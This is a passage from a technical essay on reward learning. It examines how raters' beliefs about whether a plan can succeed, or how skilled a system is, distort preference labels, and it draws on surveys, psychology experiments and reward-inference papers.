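A rater who likes the idea of a fully repaired catalogue may likewise give plan A a better chance than a rater who doesn't care about it. A developer who added the stated chances to a reward model would then overestimate how much raters' choices depend on feasibility. The developer could copy the New York design by asking raters for a choice and a chance of success, showing them the system's real success rate, and asking for both again. This design assumes that the information changes only the beliefs it is about. Wiswall and Zafar acknowledge that seeing pay figures might also lead students to give pay more weight.

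### Dividing by a stated chance

Suppose the developers of the library's system know that the former librarian's score for plan A is 3, and they ask her how likely the system is to succeed. She says 0.3. If failure is worth 0, they can divide 3 by 0.3 to recover the value she places on a full repair, which is 10. But if she says 0.2, they get 15, and if she says 0.5, they get 6.

The same slip matters much less for plan B, which has a score of 3.6 and a believed chance of 0.9. If a rater states 0.8 instead, plan B's implied worth rises from 4 to 4.5, whereas stating 0.2 instead of 0.3 for plan A raises its implied worth by 5. Dividing by the chance magnifies errors most for plans that raters think are unlikely to work, and those plans' scores most need correcting.

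The probabilities people state are often rough. In a survey that Manski describes, 552 Americans gave their chance of living to 75 and then said whether they had meant the number exactly. More than half had rounded or approximated, and 248 had a range in mind, which was 17.6 percentage points wide on average. If the librarian's "30%" stood for a range that wide, the value of a full repair to her could be anywhere from about 8 to 14.

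The division also needs a true zero, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, so scores of 0 for A and 0.6 for B fit the raters' choices between the two plans as well as 3 and 3.6. Dividing the first pair by the stated chances gives A a worth of 0 and B a worth of 0.67, which reverses the ranking that 3 and 3.6 give. If a failed attempt would do no harm, developers can set the zero by adding a third option to the comparisons, which is to leave the catalogue alone. With a score of 3, plan A would beat this option about 95% of the time. If it won 93 of 100 comparisons instead of 95, the implied worth of a full repair would fall from about 10 to 8.6, so the method needs a lot of ratings.

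If a failed attempt would do harm, the developers also need to know how bad it would be. Write $v$ for the worth of success, $f$ for the worth of failure and $p$ for the believed chance of success. The score is then

$$r = p\,v + (1-p)\,f \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{r - (1-p)\,f}{p}$$

If the librarian values a failed rebuild at −2, her score for plan A is 1.6. Dividing that by 0.3 gives 5.3, but a successful repair is worth 10 to her.

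Developers can avoid the division by asking the rater to suppose that both plans worked and say which result is better, and by how much.

### People who refuse to pay for a promise

Economists who put a value on public goods also have to separate how much people want something from whether they expect it to happen. To estimate what a clean lake is worth, they describe a clean-up scheme to households and ask how much extra tax each would pay for it. A household that answers "nothing" may not care about the lake, or it may care a great deal but not believe the council would ever clean it.

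Interviewers therefore often ask people who refuse to pay why they refused. Researchers generally treat "it isn't worth it to me" as a true zero, and "the council would waste the money" as a protest answer, meaning a refusal that doesn't show what the person thinks the lake is worth. They commonly drop protest answers before calculating an average.

Suppose that out of 100 households, 50 would pay $40 each, 20 say the lake is worth nothing to them, and 30 protest. Counting the protests as zeros gives an average of $20 per household, and dropping them gives about $29. Dropping them is correct only if the protesters value a clean lake as much as the other 70 households do on average. The true average is $32 if the protesters would all pay $40 for a guaranteed clean-up, and $20 if they don't care about the lake and mention the council only as a polite excuse.

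Researchers also disagree about which reasons count as protests. A household that says the polluter should pay may fully believe the scheme would work and object only to being charged for it. Excluding that household would then remove a respondent whose objection has nothing to do with feasibility.

A follow-up question put only to people who refuse to pay will also miss partial doubt. A household that would pay $80 for a clean-up that was sure to succeed may offer $40 if it thinks the council has only an even chance of success. The researcher records the $40 and never learns about the doubt. To catch this, a survey has to ask everyone how likely they think success is.

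Asking raters for their reasons and dropping those who rejected a plan because they doubted it would work would also remove votes from only one side. Suppose 65 of 100 raters choose plan B, and 50 of them say they did so because plan A would fail. Without those 50, plan A wins by 35 votes to 15. But those 50 haven't said which plan's result they would prefer. The share of all 100 raters who prefer plan A's result could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the 50 prefer it, to 85%, if they all do.

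### Whether people can keep the two apart

Asking people separately what they want helps only if they can answer without being influenced by what they expect. Psychologists have studied how people weigh desirability against feasibility and whether one affects how they judge the other.

In one study from *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future* (Liberman and Trope, 1998), students made a real choice between academic assignments that differed in difficulty and interest. Students choosing for the distant future gave relatively more weight to interest, while those choosing for the near future gave more to difficulty. In another study, people's plans for the distant future depended more on how desirable the activities were than on the time available.

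These results suggest that timing affects how much feasibility and desirability each count in a single answer, so the librarian might prefer plan A if the work started next year and plan B if it started on Monday. They don't show that people confuse the two judgments. Developers could set every plan in the distant future to reduce the influence of feasibility, but they wouldn't know how much the weights had changed. If they ask separate questions, they weigh the two answers themselves, and such a shift matters less.

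The evidence for the shift is also uncertain. FORRT's online replication record, *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, lists one replication, a set of four tests by Calderon and colleagues, and marks it as failed. In one test, after the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options, the estimated effect was 0.006 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.07. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman explain the shift by a link between distance and abstraction. The failed replication counts more directly against that link than against the result with the assignments.

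Sour grapes, or valuing an outcome less because it seems out of reach, would be a bigger problem for separate questions because it changes the answer about desirability itself. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people like an outcome more when it seems more likely. Before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different impressions of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win, and asked how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans rated their own candidate's victory as less desirable when it seemed less likely (sour grapes), and the opposing candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely (sweet lemons).

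In both of their studies, Kay and colleagues found this effect only when people had a personal stake in the outcome. A paid rater with no interest in libraries may therefore judge desirability with little influence from what they expect to happen. The former librarian knows most about the value of a good catalogue, but she also has more reason to play down that value if she doesn't expect to get one.

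This matters more when the options are close in value. If sour grapes led her to value a full repair at 8 instead of 10, she would still rank it well above a patch at 4, and 8 is much closer to her real view than her original score of 3. If a full repair were worth 5 to her, a similar two-point drop would put it below the patch.

Developers can't rely on a fixed correction for sour grapes, because people sometimes react in the opposite way. Research on reactance finds that people can value a freedom more when somebody restricts it. A rater who learns that the system can't carry out plan A might want it more.

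Beliefs may also change to fit feelings. Manski reports that American men put their chance of a burglary in the coming year at 16% on average and women at 17%, though only 5% of the men and 3% of the women had suffered one in the previous year. Teenagers greatly overstate their chance of dying soon, perhaps because they mix up how likely death is with how bad it would be. But Manski doubts that this is a general rule, because people show no similar pessimism about losing their jobs, and older adults estimate their chance of reaching 75 reasonably accurately.

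A developer can test directly for sour grapes, the tendency to value an outcome less because it seems unlikely. Suppose versions of the system succeed at plan A 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. The developer could randomly assign each rater to a version, tell them its success rate, and ask how good a full repair would be if it worked. Raters are judging the same result in every case, so the average rating should be the same too. If it rises with the success rate, feasibility is still affecting their answers.

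### What a separate question can repair

If the separate question works, the developers can store the librarian's scores of 10 for a full repair and 4 for a patch, and multiply each by a success rate they have measured. When the system improves, they can update the success rates without asking her again. Errors in her estimate of the chance of success no longer affect the result.

Her estimate is still a useful check on her original score. If she values a full repair at 10 and gives it a 0.3 chance, her score for plan A should be about 3. If her score is much lower, she may have been thinking about the harm from a failed attempt, or about something that neither question covered.

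The question about chances has to name the system, or the respondent may estimate her own chances of doing the task. If she is asked how likely this system is to finish all 60,000 records correctly, she knows what she is estimating, even if she has no good basis for an answer.

When the developers have no measured success rate, they have to rely on her estimate or somebody else's, and any error in it affects their choice of plan. They can measure the rate for plan A only if someone can tell a correct record from a wrong one and check enough of the 60,000 to know whether the repair worked.

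## A robot that is wrong about what a person could have chosen

A robot that learns by watching a person records what she did, but it usually can't ask her what she expected, so it has to assume what else she could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when that assumption is wrong.

Their example is a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet with flashy wrapping and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

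The robot uses the usual model of a noisy chooser, with the choice set $C$ written in. If $\theta$ is a guess about what she values and $r_\theta(c)$ is how good option $c$ would be on that guess, then

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

The robot multiplies this by the probability it gave $\theta$ beforehand, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

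Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that she cares about wrapping and 50% confident that she cares about value for money. Either way, the packet she likes better is worth 2 to her and the other is worth 1. Set $\beta$ to 1. If both packets are in $C$, she would buy the flashy one 73% of the time if she cares about wrapping and 27% of the time if she cares about value. Seeing her buy the flashy packet once therefore raises the robot's confidence that she cares about wrapping from 50% to 73%, and seeing her buy it three times raises it to 95%. If only the flashy packet is in $C$, she would buy it whatever she valued, so the robot should stay at 50% however many she buys.

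### Reading inability as dislike

Some of these errors are easy to detect. If the person does something the robot had assumed was impossible, the robot's model of the person's choices must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe default. Freedman and colleagues studied the errors that can't be detected this way.

They classified these errors by whether the person could actually choose the option she liked best in the robot's assumed set. If she could, she chose it, and the robot is right to infer that she prefers it to everything else in the set. This holds even for options she never had, because she would have turned them down anyway. If she couldn't, the robot wrongly infers that she turned down her favorite option. For example, someone who can carry only one plate at a time makes six trips to the kitchen. A robot that assumes she could have carried all six plates at once will wrongly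 conclude that she enjoys the walk.

To measure the effect of this error, the researchers simulated people crossing four grids, each with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. Each person demonstrated the best route in her choice set. The robot knew how much she valued the goal, but had to infer how she felt about lava and about each extra step. It then planned its own route. The researchers calculated its regret, the true reward it lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Regret is negative if the error helped.

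| Best option open to the person? | Robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Yes | Larger | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Larger | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the wrong choice set usually changed the robot's estimates too little to change its route. Each row has 24 runs. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad runs, including one with a regret of 24.7 that accounts for half of the row's total.

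Suppose a person can demonstrate only two routes, both poor, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set of possible routes contains both of these and some better ones, it has some evidence that she dislikes lava, because she avoided the route with more of it. It still wrongly infers that she likes long journeys. But if the set leaves out the route she rejected, and every other route in it is shorter and crosses less lava, she seems to have picked the worst route available, so the robot infers that she wants to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

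The researchers drew these choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tested one bias a real person might have, considering only routes that end at the goal. In a fifth grid, one route avoided all the lava but ended somewhere else. The simulated person therefore never considered it, and demonstrated a long route to the goal that crossed some lava. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected the safe route, and its regret was 0.666. All the demonstrations in these experiments were simulated, so the results show how large the errors can be but not how common they are.

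### Why some errors cancel out

The first two rows of the table are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must be. Suppose the best route is in both a small set and a large one, so the person demonstrates the same route whichever set she has. The robot's plan then depends only on which set it assumes. Say it earns 5 if it assumes the small set and 7 if it assumes the large one. Wrongly assuming the large set then gains 2, and wrongly assuming the small set loses 2. When both mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

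The proof requires the person to make the same choice from either set. If only one set contains the best option, her choices from the two sets would differ, and the errors may not cancel.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. That may be good advice for a robot watching demonstrations, but it doesn't help much with raters, because the choice set in a pairwise comparison is the two options on the screen, and the developer already assumes the largest possible set.

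The error takes another form here, because a rater can see an option and still treat it as unavailable. If she decides that nobody could carry out plan A, her real choice set contains only plan B, but the formula still includes both. If she would have preferred plan A's result, plan B is the worst option in the assumed set, as in the lava example, and her label counts as evidence for the opposite of what she values. In the simulations, assuming too large a set did limited damage even when the best option was unavailable, partly because the person had usually turned down something worse as well. That reason doesn't apply to a rater who has ruled out one of two plans, because she has no other option to turn down.

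A model of a rater like the former librarian, who doubted plan A without ruling it out, needs to include what she believes would happen if the system tried it. Roboticists call these beliefs a person's internal model of the dynamics, meaning how likely she thinks each action is to lead to each result.

### The same goal with different beliefs

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs change the feedback real people give. They asked 211 people to help plan routes for a cartoon elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable, and told the rest that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't learn whether it slipped.

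Participants compared pairs of routes, corrected routes by dragging points on them, and placed obstacles to make the elf stop and replan. The researchers measured how close the resulting routes were to the best ones for slippery ground and for stable ground. The two groups differed by about one standard deviation. Participants' ratings of how likely the elf was to slip accounted for just over half of this difference when the map showed grass and about a third when it showed ice.

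The rest of the difference is harder to interpret. A single rating may measure people's beliefs only roughly, or some participants may have taken the message as a hint about which routes to choose, although it only described the ground. The message was also much blunter than whatever causes most real misunderstandings. Still, the effect didn't differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer probably can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

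### Learning beliefs from known goals

If a person's goals are known, her behaviour can show what she believes. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first watched people do tasks with known goals and inferred the beliefs about dynamics that would make their actions sensible. They then used those beliefs to interpret what the same people did when the goal was unknown. The key assumption is that people's actions would be nearly optimal if their beliefs were true.

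One known task isn't enough, because the simple belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything a person does in it. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, since the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in all of them.

The researchers tried the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, and the method found that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added software that worked out where a player expected each thrust to take the craft and fired the thrusters needed to take it there. Players crashed less often and landed successfully more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

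This is only indirect evidence that the method found the players' beliefs. The software also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier for anyone to land.

The researchers tested the second stage, inferring an unknown goal, only on simulated people. A standard method that assumed these people's beliefs were correct failed to learn their goals, while the two-stage method succeeded. A method that tried to learn goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say that learning the beliefs is usually too difficult when the goals are unknown.

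Economists also use known rewards to identify beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server in a match, whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

A developer could give raters a known goal by paying them. Suppose raters earn $10 if they pick plan A and it succeeds, or $4 if they pick plan B and it succeeds. A rater who cares only about the money will pick B if she thinks A's chance of success is less than 0.4 times B's. By varying the payments, the developer could work out how likely she thinks A is to succeed relative to B. This method would work less well for the former librarian, who also cares about the catalogue, and it would require someone to check whether each plan had succeeded.

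### Learning goals and beliefs from ratings

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) tried to learn both what a person wants and what she believes the robot can do. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors and so stays out of the living room. An owner who doesn't know this gives it low ratings for missing a room, although she would approve if she knew why.

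Their method assumes that a person first imagines the best thing the robot could do, given her goals and her beliefs about it, and then rates its actual behaviour by how well it matches. For a sequence of $n$ actions, the predicted rating is

$$\text{rating} = \gamma_{\max} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the robot would take action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ if it behaved as she thinks best. The method looks for the goals and beliefs that together best explain her ratings, starting from assumptions about which are likely.

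In one simulation, a person believed the robot's "up" and "down" controls were swapped. The method roughly recovered her goals and beliefs. A version that assumed her beliefs were correct produced rewards that were more than twice as far from the true ones and pointed in the opposite direction.

The researchers also asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. Some rated a humanoid robot and others rated a mobile robot that did the same things. Each group had 12 people after the researchers removed unreliable responses. Before giving any ratings, the humanoid group said spills were more likely and that they cared more about the robot getting wet. They were wrong about the spills, because the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The method's estimates matched both groups' answers, while the version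 that assumed correct beliefs estimated that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet.

With so few people, this is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers could check the estimates only because they had asked people directly what they believed and wanted. If those answers are reliable enough to check the method, a developer might do better to use them instead.

### Clips that show what happened

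*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) looks at comparisons between short clips of behaviour. In one example, a robot searches for treasure on a grid, where each step has a small cost. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the treasure, and the other shows it taking one step away, towards the left edge. The standard model adds up the rewards in each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the shorter one. But most people would prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer to the treasure. Someone who thought the robot could leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, might prefer the shorter clip.

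Marklund and Van Roy therefore give each clip a score with two parts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum is the reward for what happens in the clip. $V(s_T)$ is the further reward that the person expects after the clip ends in situation $s_T$. Her expectation doesn't have to be correct, because the method estimates both $V$ and $r$ from her choices. The main assumption is that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and thinks that a clip's effects eventually wear off. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under this assumption, if $r$ and $V$ fit all her preferences between clips, then $r$ correctly represents her goals.

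"Separating Feasibility from Desirability in Human Preference Judgments" tested its method on two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons on a grid of only 25 squares to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the reward's range. It learned faster when the two clips being compared ended on the same square, because the expected future was the same for both and cancelled out.

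Clips make this possible because they show outcomes. The librarian compared written plans that had not been carried out, so her whole score was $V$, which mixes worth and chance. To use this method, the developers would have to show her work the system had done, such as a repaired catalogue in use.

If a developer leaves $V$ out of the model, $V$ can end up in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that when people compare single steps from the same starting point, the standard method can learn $V$ instead of $r$. It then rewards the system for reaching situations that people think lead to something good, whether or not those situations are good in themselves.

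Even a small amount of this confusion can be disastrous. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 100, but the system must first spend one step at a halfway point, where the reward is −1. After reaching the goal, it waits an average of 98 steps before it can try again. This cycle earns 99 every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. If the learned reward for the halfway point is 5 instead of −1, because people associate it with progress, the system expects 5 per step from staying there forever and only 1.05 per step from going on to the goal. It therefore stays, and receives a true reward of −1 per step instead of the 0.99 it could have earned.

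A rater's beliefs about what will work can therefore inflate a reward as well as lower it. If raters think photographing title pages leads to a better catalogue, and the reward model stores that belief as value, the system may keep photographing title pages without correcting any records. The example is deliberately extreme, and Marklund and colleagues expect reward and expectation to mix less neatly in practice.

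### A proof that behaviour isn't enough

These methods all make assumptions about how people turn their goals and beliefs into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all her false beliefs, biases and mistakes. Her policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every situation, is then

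$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer who knows $\pi$ completely still can't work out $R$, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. For example, the person might be good at getting what she wants, or she might want something else and be bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that she wants nothing and happens to act as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and so never makes a mistake.

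A third problem remains even if we rule out both of these. Any sensible explanation has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and always chooses the worst way to get it. The former librarian, for example, would want the catalogue ruined but always choose the worst way to ruin it. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the original explanation, because a computer program for the opposite one only needs two extra minus signs. More observations can't help either, because both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour.

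Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She stays in the game. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has a stronger one. These goals are opposites, but staying in the game makes sense for either one when combined with the matching belief about Bob's hand.

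Watching Alice play when she knew Bob's hand would normally settle the matter, because we assume that she tries to get what she wants. But that assumption doesn't come from watching her.

### Assumptions and data that get round the proof

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they are about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting rationally. They think people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about what someone else wants. The proof therefore shows only that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than behaviour, not that inferring people's goals is hopeless.

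Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies when we don't know how a person reaches decisions. They assume in advance how people produce ratings, so only the person's goals and beliefs are left to find. This is a fair reply, but they accept that several combinations of goals and beliefs may still fit the same ratings. Their results also depend on people producing ratings the way Gong and Zhang assume.

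More recent work adds other kinds of information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour for which the true reward is known, so that it learns how people's actions, including their mistakes, relate to their goals. The method did almost as well as possible on an earlier test of learning from flawed behaviour. It requires the people in the examples to behave like the people whose behaviour it will later interpret. A developer could collect such examples by assigning goals to raters, but raters may judge an assigned goal differently from one they care about.

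In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a person gets better at pursuing her goals over time, so an observer can learn from her even if she starts out acting badly. They prove that such learning is possible in some settings and impossible in others. The assumption suits people who see the results of their choices, but raters often don't see them.

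An approximately correct assumption can still be useful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. When the assumed model was close to how these people behaved, the error in the inferred reward was usually small, although in theory a small mismatch can cause a large error.

Accurate predictions aren't enough, however, because the account in which the librarian wants a ruined catalogue predicts her choices perfectly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travellers' preferences from their journeys, warns that two methods can predict the same behaviour even though the rewards they learn mean different things.

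The proof also applies when developers ask raters directly, because answering is a form of behaviour. If the librarian says that a full repair would be better than a patch, supposing both worked, a developer still has to assume that she understood the question and answered honestly. That is much easier to accept than the assumption behind a standard reward model, which is that her choice between the two plans shows only how much she values each one.

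## Raters of a self-driving car and their beliefs about its skill

Developers have to assume something about how a rater's beliefs affect her answers. Dandekar and colleagues propose that someone comparing two clips of a system at work judges them partly by what she thinks the system can do. They tested this on people watching a car drive, then asked what raters should believe if their answers will be used to train the system.

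In their example, a car can reach its destination by a road along a cliff or by a longer road away from the edge. A skilled driver should take the cliff road to save time, but a clumsy one should take the longer road. A rater with the same desire for a quick journey and no fall can therefore give opposite labels, depending on how well she thinks the car drives.

### Three accounts of what a rater compares

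In the standard, return-based account, a rater adds up the rewards in each clip, $\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows the weakness of the return-based account with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the return during the clip, so the return-based account predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash.

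Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward a perfect driver would expect from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total expected from taking action $a$ first and driving perfectly after that. The regret of a clip is what its actions gave up:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Lower regret is better. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret even if bad luck spoils the result, while buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins. When Knox and colleagues collected real preferences about a delivery game played on a grid, regret predicted them better than return did. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based on return don't guarantee this in several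 settings, including one-step clips.

The regret-based account assumes that raters can recognise perfect driving, which Knox and colleagues admit is less likely where raters have less expertise. It also judges every action by what a perfect driver would do next, although the car in the clip may not drive perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues therefore use what the rater believes the system will do next. $Q^b(s,a)$ is the total reward she expects if the system takes action $a$ and then performs as she believes it can. A rater who believes the system is perfect has $Q^b = Q^*$, and she judges by regret.

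An invented example shows how much the accounts can differ. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the long road is worth 8, and going over the edge is worth −90. Each clip shows only the car turning onto one of the roads, before anything good or bad has happened. Both clips start from the same junction, so $V^*$ is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

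| Account | What the rater compares | Cliff road | Long road | Chance she prefers the cliff road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-based | $r(s,a)$ | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Regret-based | $Q^*(s,a)$ | 10 | 8 | 88% |
| Belief-based, 1% chance of a fall | $Q^b(s,a)$ | 9 | 8 | 73% |
| Belief-based, 5% chance of a fall | $Q^b(s,a)$ | 5 | 8 | 5% |

The roads are equally good when the chance of a fall is 2%, so a rater whose estimate of that chance is off by only a few percentage points can prefer the worse road.

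In Marklund and Van Roy's model, a clip's score includes what the person expects after it ends, but the model doesn't explain where that expectation comes from. The belief-based account ties it to the system's skill, which a developer can measure and tell raters about. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) takes a similar approach because people may not know what perfect behaviour looks like. Its model requires raters only to estimate how well the policy they are watching will do from then on.

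The same problem arises when raters judge a language model's unfinished reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical rater comparing two partial solutions, one of which is on the best path but has earned nothing so far. She prefers that solution if she imagines a good continuation, but may prefer the other if she imagines a bad one.

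### Praise for a bad dog

Researchers had already found that people's feedback depends on what they think of the learner. In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without crossing any green ones. They learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. Each dog's first two runs matched that level. On the third, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest route.

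The trainers responded on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). For the first step of the detour, people with a "bad" dog gave an average of 9.8, people with an "alright" dog gave −18.3 and people with a "good" one gave −10.8. The difference between the last two wasn't significant, but both differed clearly from the first.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this by supposing that people score an action against the learner's usual performance:

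$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the dog's current policy, $V^\pi(s)$ is what the dog would normally achieve from situation $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is what it would achieve if it took action $a$ first. The dog's skill affects both the standard it has to beat and what will happen after the action. If two clips start from the same situation, $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for both, so the standard drops out of the comparison, but what will happen next still matters. Praise for a bad dog's detour could come entirely from the lower standard, so it doesn't show that beliefs about skill would change a comparison.

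### Fifteen pairs of driving clips

Dandekar and colleagues tested comparisons directly with 259 people. Some watched a video of a car driving safely, others watched a video of it driving unsafely, and a third group saw no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious, so participants couldn't just pick the car that obeyed the law.

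People who had seen safe driving favoured the faster clips more than people who had seen unsafe driving did (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw safe driving favours the faster clips more about two times in three, leaving ties aside.

Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. This could easily happen even if both videos worked. If the no-video group were halfway between the other two, each gap would be a delta of about 0.15, but with 46 people in each group, a gap has to reach roughly 0.24 to be significant. A study of this size would detect a true gap of 0.15 only about one time in four. We therefore can't tell from this result which video had the effect, or whether raters who have seen no video tend to trust a car too much or too little.

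The exclusions are a bigger worry. They left only 146 of the 259 participants, and the analysis used 46 per group. It also used only the answers that participants were most confident about. There is a reasonable case for this, because guesses add noise that can hide a real effect. But participants judged their confidence after watching the video, so the video may have affected which answers counted.

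Suppose two people each choose the faster clip in 8 of the 15 pairs. The first has just watched safe driving and feels sure about six of her fast choices and three of her cautious ones. The second has just watched a near miss and feels sure about three of his fast choices and six of his cautious ones. If we keep only the confident answers, she chose the faster clip in 67% of the remaining pairs and he chose it in 33%. A reward model trained on all their answers would get data without this difference, since both chose the faster clip equally often.

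The videos might also have changed something other than beliefs about skill. A near miss could make a crash seem worse as well as more likely, and either change would push people towards the cautious clip. The cartoon elf experiment by Shaheen, West and Zhang is stronger on this point because the researchers also measured participants' beliefs, though these were about the ground rather than the elf's skill. Together, the two studies make it likely that expectations affect labels, but the size of the effect for real raters is still uncertain.

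### What raters ought to believe

If beliefs affect labels, one response is to get rid of them by asking raters to assume that the system will do everything perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and an agent moving around a grid, where they could set both the agent's real skill and the skill that raters assumed. They made the agent less reliable by adding noise to its behaviour. These are some of the returns it earned after training:

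| Agent's real noise | Raters assume no noise | Raters assume the true level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

When the agent was flawless, raters who wrongly assumed a noise level of 0.3 lowered its return from 7.92 to 1.71. When the agent was very noisy, raters who knew about the noise got better results than raters who assumed none, but the agent did badly either way.

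In the row for 0.1, raters who ignored a little noise produced more than twice the return of raters who allowed for it, which goes against the simple rule that accurate beliefs are best. This could be chance, or some beliefs may produce labels that are easier to learn from. Whatever the reason, a developer shouldn't expect every small correction to raters' beliefs to improve the system.

In these examples, too much caution also did more damage than too much confidence, with a loss of 6.21 for the flawless agent compared with 1.09 for the noisiest one. The difference depends on how bad failure is. In the cliff example, a car with a 20% chance of falling has a value of −10 on the cliff road and 8 on the long one, so a rater who thought it was perfect would lower its value by 18.

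Dandekar and colleagues also prove a bound on how much performance the final policy can lose because raters hold wrong beliefs about the agent. The bound depends on the mismatch between the raters' beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs.

A simple version of the argument shows why a bound of this kind exists. Let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the true worth of an action when the system then does as well as its abilities allow. Suppose the rater's estimate $Q^b$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from it, and the system learns to choose the action she values most, $a_b$, when the best choice would have been $a_c$. Then

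$$Q^c(s,a_b) \;\ge\; Q^b(s,a_b) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q^b(s,a_c) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q^c(s,a_c) - 2\varepsilon$$

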